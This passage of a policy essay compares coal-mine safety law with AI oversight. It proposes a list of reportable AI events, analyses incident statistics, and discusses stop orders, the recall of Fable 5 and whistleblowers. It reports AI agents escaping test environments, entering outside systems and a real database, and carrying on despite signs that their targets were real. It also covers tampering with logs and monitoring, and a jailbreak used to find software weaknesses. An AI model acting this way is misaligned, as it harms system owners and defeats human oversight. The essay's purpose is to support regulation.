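By comparison, Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic released in September, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of test runs, or 1,500 per 100,000. That is about 350 times the previous figure, but it doesn't show that the new model is 350 times as dangerous, because Anthropic deliberately set tasks that the model couldn't complete without escaping and counted attempts as well as successes. Incident rates are comparable only when the tests and definitions are the same.

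Test runs are also a poor unit for calculating incident rates, because one run may last a few minutes and another several days. Hours of agent activity would be closer to the hours worked that mine operators report. Developers could report separate quarterly totals for testing, internal work and customers' use. Auditors would have to check the totals, since a company could lower its incident rate by overstating its hours, as at least one coal company did.

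### A trial list of reportable events

A closed list for AI should depend on facts that a company can establish quickly, as most of the mine list does. The developer shouldn't have to decide what a model intended, or wait for someone to get hurt. A list along these lines might be:

| Event | When the developer must report it | Is it a near miss in the mining sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | A model's actions or a failed safeguard may have contributed | No, it is an accident |
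| Loss of a model | An outsider copies the weights or gains use of a restricted model | Not yet, because harm may still follow |
| Entry into an outside system | The developer's agent gets into a system or account without the owner's permission | Yes, if it does no serious harm |
| Escape from a test | An agent reaches a network or machine outside the written test plan | Yes |
| Tampering with records | An agent alters logs of its activity or switches off monitoring | Yes |
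| Safeguard off | A promised safeguard is off for more than an hour during use, without written approval | No, it is a hazard |
| Dangerous capability found late | A model crosses a danger threshold after people have begun using it without the safeguards required at that level | No, it is a hazard |
| Severe misuse | The developer finds that a customer used a model to attempt a mass-casualty attack or an attack on critical infrastructure | Yes, if the attempt failed |

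This list would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and all three of Anthropic's incidents. Some cases would still be difficult.

If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can't get them back, and the thief may use them a year later. After a near miss at a mine, by contrast, the danger has usually passed or can be fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos, a model it had shared with only a few partners. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes people using the model through a contractor's system. They apparently didn't have the weights, so a rule covering only stolen weights would not have applied. Anthropic didn't know at first whether the report was true. A developer should have to notify the government as soon as it has credible evidence, and could withdraw the notice if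 the report turned out to be false.

**An agent outside its test environment.** The word "escape" suggests that the agent knew it was breaking out. OpenAI's models did break out of a closed environment, but Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access when they did. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model carried on despite signs that its targets were real, while in the third it eventually stopped by itself. These differences matter to an investigator, but they shouldn't affect whether the developer has to report. Failed attempts to get out could instead be reported as a total in the quarterly return. If developers had to report every attempt individually, a regulator might receive 20,000 reports a year, and reading each for an hour would occupy ten people full time.

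In Anthropic's most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. This was a near miss in relation to the severe harms that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, but it was more than that for the organization involved. Similarly, a methane ignition that destroys a machine is a near miss for the miners but an accident for the machine's owner.

Missing roof bolts in a mine are a violation, but the operator doesn't have to report them as an accident unless the roof falls. Nobody sees inside an AI developer as often as inspectors see inside a coal mine, so there is a good argument for making developers report a safeguard found switched off, even if no harm followed. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, but so is the 10-minute limit for fires underground, and both are easy to check. Companies also switch off safeguards on purpose to find out what a model can do,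 as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in these tests. With written approval, they wouldn't have to report that decision, but they would still have to report any escape. One weakness is that a company that makes few promises in its safety framework would have fewer safeguards to report on.

**A dangerous capability found late.** In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security. Whether this counts as late depends on what employees and agents had already been doing with the model. The mining equivalent would be to learn that a coal seam contains much more methane than the ventilation plan assumed. A rule that only required companies to report such discoveries would reward them for testing late or badly, because a company can't report a capability it hasn't found.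 Arnold and Llerena warn that this problem arises whenever the duty to report depends on a risk assessment. The solution is to require the tests too, with a minimum standard and a deadline.

A mine operator controls its site, but an AI developer may never learn that a customer misused a model's answer. A customer who downloads a model with public weights can run it without leaving the developer any record. Even when the developer sees the conversation, it may not be able to tell a novelist's research from a real plan. Misuse reports will therefore always be incomplete, and a low number of them would not show that misuse is rare.

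### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer can hide an AI incident more easily than a mine operator can hide a death, because fewer outsiders may know about it. The two organizations that Anthropic reached didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. In this respect, AI incidents are more like the minor injuries that mines often left out of their reports.

Companies that disclose incidents voluntarily also suffer for it. OpenAI published its account in July and was facing a lawsuit from California by November. A competitor that never looked for such incidents, or never announced them, would have avoided the attention. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about scrutiny in general. If every developer had to report, being honest would hurt each of them less.

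This may be part of the reason OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, after lobbying against the law in 2025. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports an expert's view that the costs could also hold back smaller competitors. OpenAI may well have had both reasons, and the proposal would close a gap either way.

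Experience in coal mining suggests that clear rules matter more than the threat of penalties. Under SB 53, a company that can argue that its incident didn't have to be reported has little reason to fear a penalty. A closed list of reportable incidents would leave less room for that argument.

Employees can report what their company leaves out. According to Kodama and Chen, SB 53 requires large developers to let risk staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. But Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people with special protection.

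### Confidential or public reports

California keeps AI incident reports confidential by exempting them from its Public Records Act, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. Developers and members of the public submit the reports through a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary without company names.

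There are good reasons to keep incident reports secret. A detailed report could show attackers how to break into the victim's systems, and a company may write more frankly if journalists and competitors won't read it. Anthropic at first withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organizations whose systems its models had entered.

But the best evidence from 2026 favors making incident reports public. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and found intrusions that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. If OpenAI had instead reported confidentially to an office in Sacramento, Anthropic might not have looked. MSHA likewise publishes its fatality alerts so that other mine operators will check for the same hazards.

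Outsiders can also help interpret an incident if they have enough detail. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wanted OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026).

As a reasonable compromise, the developer could send a confidential notice at once, and the government could publish a fuller account after the company and its victims had fixed the weaknesses. The published account should name the developer, because a company can't work out from a yearly total without names which of its own tests to check.

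The public depends on news reports and unofficial databases to learn about AI incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of these incidents. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary written by an AI program. Such a monitor can collect and classify public information, but it can't include incidents that companies have kept secret.

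Governments also need to share reports with each other. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict sharing of companies' assessments of their internal AI use, because the federal government is better placed to handle national security threats. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so American officials might eventually learn about an American company's incident from the Commission.

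### What California has learned so far

California's law has so far produced little public evidence about incidents. It didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and Mission Local reports that it didn't cover the later cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta either. The first yearly summary isn't due until 2027, so there is no official count of reports.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That duty is separate from incident reporting, and an outsider could make the allegation only because OpenAI's promise was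 public. Nobody outside the emergency office can check whether a developer has sent a confidential report.

The emergency office argues that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is fair, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incoming information about incidents. But OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face unprecedented, and the threshold in a reporting law is too high when it leaves out the most serious known incident of its kind.

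### Whether counts could show that oversight works

Coal mining deaths were common enough in the 1960s for researchers to see the rate fall within a few years. AI disasters would hopefully be much rarer. Suppose serious AI incidents happen once a year on average, and better oversight reduces them to one every two years. How long would it take to show that the fall was real?

Researchers usually want no more than a 5 percent chance of finding a change when there isn't one, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If incidents happen independently of each other, the period they need to observe both before and after the change is approximately

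years = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ [2 × (√*a* − √*b*)²],

where *a* and *b* are the yearly numbers of incidents before and after. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. The formula uses square roots because the square root of a random count varies by about the same amount whether the count is large or small. For a fall from 1 to 0.5 a year, this gives

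7.84 ÷ [2 × (1 − 0.707)²] = about 46 years.

Researchers would need 46 years of records from before the new oversight and another 46 from after it. More frequent events need much less time:

| What researchers count | Yearly number before | Yearly number after | Time needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents, halved | 1 | 0.5 | 46 years |
| Serious AI incidents, cut by nine-tenths | 1 | 0.1 | 8 years |
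| AI near misses, halved | 50 | 25 | 11 months |
| Coal deaths at the 1965–1969 level, halved | 246 | 123 | 10 weeks |

The coal figure is a little too low, because explosions kill many miners at once, so those deaths aren't independent. The difference is still very large. AI regulators can't learn whether their rules work by waiting for disasters, even if they are willing to accept them.

A period without serious incidents also proves little. If they happened once a year on average, there would still be a 5 percent chance of going three years without one. And there is no earlier rate of AI disasters to compare with.

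Near misses are much more promising. The more than 80 incidents alleged in California's lawsuit came from OpenAI alone, so 50 a year across the industry is plausible. But the 11 months depend on conditions that would be hard to meet.

Counts of reported near misses would show whether safety was improving only if developers reported the same share of them each year. Suppose the true number falls from 50 to 25 a year, but stricter rules raise the share that companies report from 40 to 80 percent. The regulator would receive 20 reports a year before and after, and would see no improvement. Something like this happened with coal injuries after 1986. A new AI reporting law would probably also raise the share reported at first, so its early years would make a poor baseline.

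The near misses also have to be independent. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and four of Anthropic's six runs affected the same organization. If 50 reports a year came from ten underlying faults, five reports each, researchers would need about four and a half years on each side instead of 11 months. A regulator should therefore count the faults rather than the agents or runs. It should also divide the count by hours of agent activity, because a company that doubles its testing can expect about twice as many near misses even if its safety hasn't changed.

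Finally, near misses have to rise and fall with disasters. They are likely to when they have the same cause. A small methane ignition and a mine explosion both start with gas and a spark, and an agent that breaks into one company during a test has got past the controls that should also stop it from doing something worse. But extra inspections after a death in a coal mine reduced minor accidents without a clear effect on the most serious ones, so the connection can't be assumed. For biological weapons it may not exist, because a developer may see no near misses before a customer succeeds, and a fall in the number of escaped agents would not show whether that danger had changed.

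## Whether stop orders and protected insiders would work for AI

Inspections and reports protect people only if someone can act on the findings. An inspector can order people out of a coal mine, and miners can tell the inspector where to look. The fourth premise requires that inspectors and employees be able to do something similar at AI developers.

### What a withdrawal order does

One morning in the late 1980s, an MSHA inspector found machinery without guards at a mine run by a company called Eastern, and issued imminent danger orders at 8:21. By 8:45 Eastern had installed the guards and taught the miners safer procedures, according to FMSHRC (1991). Eastern later contested the orders, admitting that the conditions existed but denying that they resulted from an unwarrantable failure.

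The orders kept miners away from the danger, stopped Eastern's work in those places for 24 minutes, and let the company argue its case afterward. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, the inspector must describe the danger and the area in writing, and the order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger and its causes are gone. The West Virginia Code is stricter, because before an order ends, state officials must inspect the mine or area thoroughly and the operator must correct any violations they find.

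Inspectors can be wrong to issue a stop order. In FMSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), an inspector had issued an imminent danger order over diesel vehicles whose drivers had a poor view, but the order was overturned on review. MSHA publishes a list of its imminent danger orders since July 2010 but leaves out those that were overturned, so we can't use it to tell how often inspectors are wrong.

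### Four ways to stop an AI developer

An order to an AI developer has to keep the danger from reaching people, because the public can't get away from a model the way miners can leave a mine.

| Order | Who is at risk | What a wrongful order costs | Can it still prevent the harm? | What would show that the hazard is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Mainly the public, later on | Idle computers and lost time | Usually, since outsiders don't have the model yet | Hard to say, unless the order names a specific fault |
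| Cut an agent's access | Owners of the systems it can reach | Hours of work, or more if customers depend on it | Yes, if it comes quickly | The agent can't get out when the company reruns the task |
| Halt internal use | The company, and outsiders if agents escape | Slower research and engineering | Partly, since the model's past work remains | Complete tests and working safeguards |
| Withdraw a released model | The public, including people who never used it | Every customer loses the model | Only if the company controls every copy | Outsiders fail to defeat the new safeguards |

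A training run is easy to pause, because developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model and can resume from the latest one. OpenAI paused training in September. If a two-month run uses $100 million of computing, each idle day wastes about $1.7 million, and a 45-day pause wastes $75 million, unless the company finds other work for the computers.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Obeying would be much cheaper for this run, but if the run cost more than $600 million, each idle day would cost more than the fine. The bill would also make willful violations a crime, which may matter more to executives.

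Cutting off an agent's access is the closest equivalent to clearing one section of a mine. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days, so a stop order in the first few hours could have prevented most of it, if anyone had noticed in time. A sudden stop could also do harm, for example if the agent was halfway through repairing a hospital's computers. Mine law lets the people needed to fix a danger stay behind, and an AI order could leave time for a person to take over the agent's task.

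Halting internal use doesn't take anything away from the public. When OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August, it set stronger security as a fairly clear condition for resuming. A condition is harder to write if the concern is that a model might escape human control, because good test results prove little. A halt also can't undo what the model has already done, such as writing code for its successor.

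### The recall of Fable 5

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw a released model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

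The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to its model Fable 5 gave no details of the danger, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards, and used it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

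Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can at least check it by testing the models Anthropic listed.

The department lifted the order on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. A guard on a machine removes a known hazard, but a classifier that stops one jailbreak may not stop the next. Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably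 impossible.

The government acted as quickly as a mine inspector would, but without the written explanation that mine law requires. It didn't publish the order, the reason or the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely authority. It also reports speculation that the government had targeted Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) takes no side on whether the order was wise but criticizes the government for giving the company no due process.

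Officials also had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Inspectors could use such a scale, though the government should be wary of adopting one written by the companies it would restrict.

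### Models with public weights

Anthropic could switch Fable off because it ran the model on computers it controlled or had contracts for. If a model's weights have been published, an order could make the developer remove the files from its website but wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

A bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that had published a model's weights could not shut it down completely, so the bill might in effect ban publishing the weights of the models it covers. By contrast, a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly described a version of SB 53 that only required developers to disclose whether they could shut down models "under their control".

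A dangerous model can't be recalled once its weights are public, so the government has to decide before release. Wrongly delaying a safe model for a month only makes its users wait a month. This is a good argument for requiring approval before a company publishes the weights of its most capable models, even if other releases need none. The tests for approval would have to cover the model with its safeguards removed, because people who download it can remove them.

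### How much danger should justify an order

A mine inspector can order people out to protect a single miner. For a stop order, the July version of the FRONTIER Act required a "present or impending" risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Even the explosion at Upper Big Branch, which killed or seriously injured 31 people, would not have met the casualty threshold.

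During the attack on Hugging Face, an official applying this test would have had to predict mass casualties from an intrusion that hurt nobody. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would also have had to convince a federal court, possibly after the attack was over. Hashim says the draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

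The recall of Fable is the best argument for a high threshold for stop orders. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. An inspector can see that a machine has no guard, and Eastern didn't deny that its guards were missing, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable was dangerous at all. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal paper, argues that an agency overseeing AI must act quickly, but that requiring approval may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to fair notice and a hearing.

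The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If an order would certainly prevent the harm, it is worth issuing when the probability of harm is higher than

cost of the order ÷ cost of the harm.

Stopping a mine section for a day costs at most $96,000 in the earlier example. If we value a life at $6.5 million, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues do, the order is justified when it has at least a 1.5 percent chance of preventing a death. A 45-day training pause that costs $75 million is justified by a 7.5 percent chance of preventing $1 billion in harm, or a 0.075 percent chance of preventing $100 billion. Cutting off an AI agent might cost $50,000, which a 1 percent chance of preventing a $5 million break-in would justify.

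Officials can't estimate these probabilities precisely, but the differences are large enough that a single threshold for all four kinds of order makes little sense. An inspector could reasonably cut off one agent on the spot, while a recall that affects millions of customers should need a senior official, written reasons and a quick hearing.

To balance speed with fairness, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, but would require the Secretary to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need fresh findings. Mine orders have no expiry date. Deadlines protect companies from officials who never finish a review, but they also let a company resume because the agency lacks the staff to finish in time. The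 Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which would let a developer release a model if the government's testers missed their deadline.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, long before most of its other measures. Until the safety standards were in place, officials would again be deciding what counts as dangerous with little guidance.

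Mine law also has a slower procedure, in section 107(b), for dangers that are not yet imminent. It applies when existing technology can't fix a condition and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining won't lead to an imminent danger. The government then investigates, holds a public hearing if anyone asks for one, and may order people out until the condition is fixed. This procedure fits the risk of losing control of a future AI model better than the emergency procedure does, because there is time for a hearing and the developer would have to offer some assurance that continuing was safe.

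### Rivals at home and abroad

Stopping work at one coal mine protects its miners even if other mines keep operating, and its customers can buy coal elsewhere. Stopping one AI developer, however, only delays the danger to the public if a rival builds the same dangerous model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes companies that believe the risk is real but won't stop alone because they fear giving the lead to a less careful competitor.

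One argument for stop orders is that a government can apply the same test to every developer in the country, so the most cautious company doesn't have to volunteer to stop. The state lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws have instead asked the companies to agree on a slower pace and let outsiders verify it (Sen. Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). An agreement could start sooner than a law, but a company could leave it.

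Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because a US order can't stop a training run in China. American companies could lose their lead during a long pause, and the pause wouldn't protect anyone from an equally capable Chinese model. This objection is weaker for short orders. Cutting off an agent for an afternoon, or halting internal use until the company has secured the model's weights, gives a rival very little advantage. Better security would also make the model harder for a foreign government to steal.

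### Miners and AI staff as sources of warnings

Miners have a strong reason to report a bad roof, because it could fall on them. Employees of an AI developer share the risk of a catastrophe with everyone else, but a whistleblower faces the consequences of reporting it alone. Employees often hold shares that could lose value if the government stops a model, and they sign confidentiality agreements. Few belong to a union, so most have nothing like the safety committees at union mines.

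Copying the mine rules on retaliation would not fully protect AI researchers. A miner who gets the job back recovers most of what was lost, but a researcher may also have lost shares that would have vested during the dispute, so a law should restore those too.

Some insiders have spoken out anyway. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the competitive pressure they faced, but didn't call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but didn't yet have a plan to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than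 people.

Hubinger's post was a personal view, not a formal reply from the company, but it shows that an employee could say something very alarming in public while still working there. The outside evaluators Amodei promised to let in that month could check the company's claims, but they wouldn't remove the pressure Coxon described.

These warnings have had some political effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" when they asked the Senate for binding safety standards. However, they listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserved attention, not among their minimum demands.

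An inspector could do little with a warning like Coxon's, because it doesn't identify a particular model or fault. A miner who requests an inspection usually says which part of the mine is dangerous. The AI equivalent would be a report that a monitor has been off since Tuesday, or that a team skipped a test. Employees are much less likely to post such details publicly, since they may be trade secrets and could help attackers. They need a confidential way to report them to officials who can inspect.

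AI insiders also need protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. Bullock points out that the June draft of the federal bill protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, whom state laws already protected. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. Miners can already report such dangers, and the protection matters even more in AI because developers have few binding standards to violate.

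In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. Former employees can speak more freely, and resignations put pressure on a company. But their knowledge soon goes out of date, and the colleagues who remain may be less worried about safety. Mine law is meant to keep miners who complain in their jobs, where they can see whether anything changes.

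Silence from staff would be poor evidence that a developer is safe. The miners at Upper Big Branch kept quiet because they feared for their jobs. If the engineers in the imaginary inspection had had a safe way to report the untested model, any of them could have told the government about it on the first day instead of the ninth.
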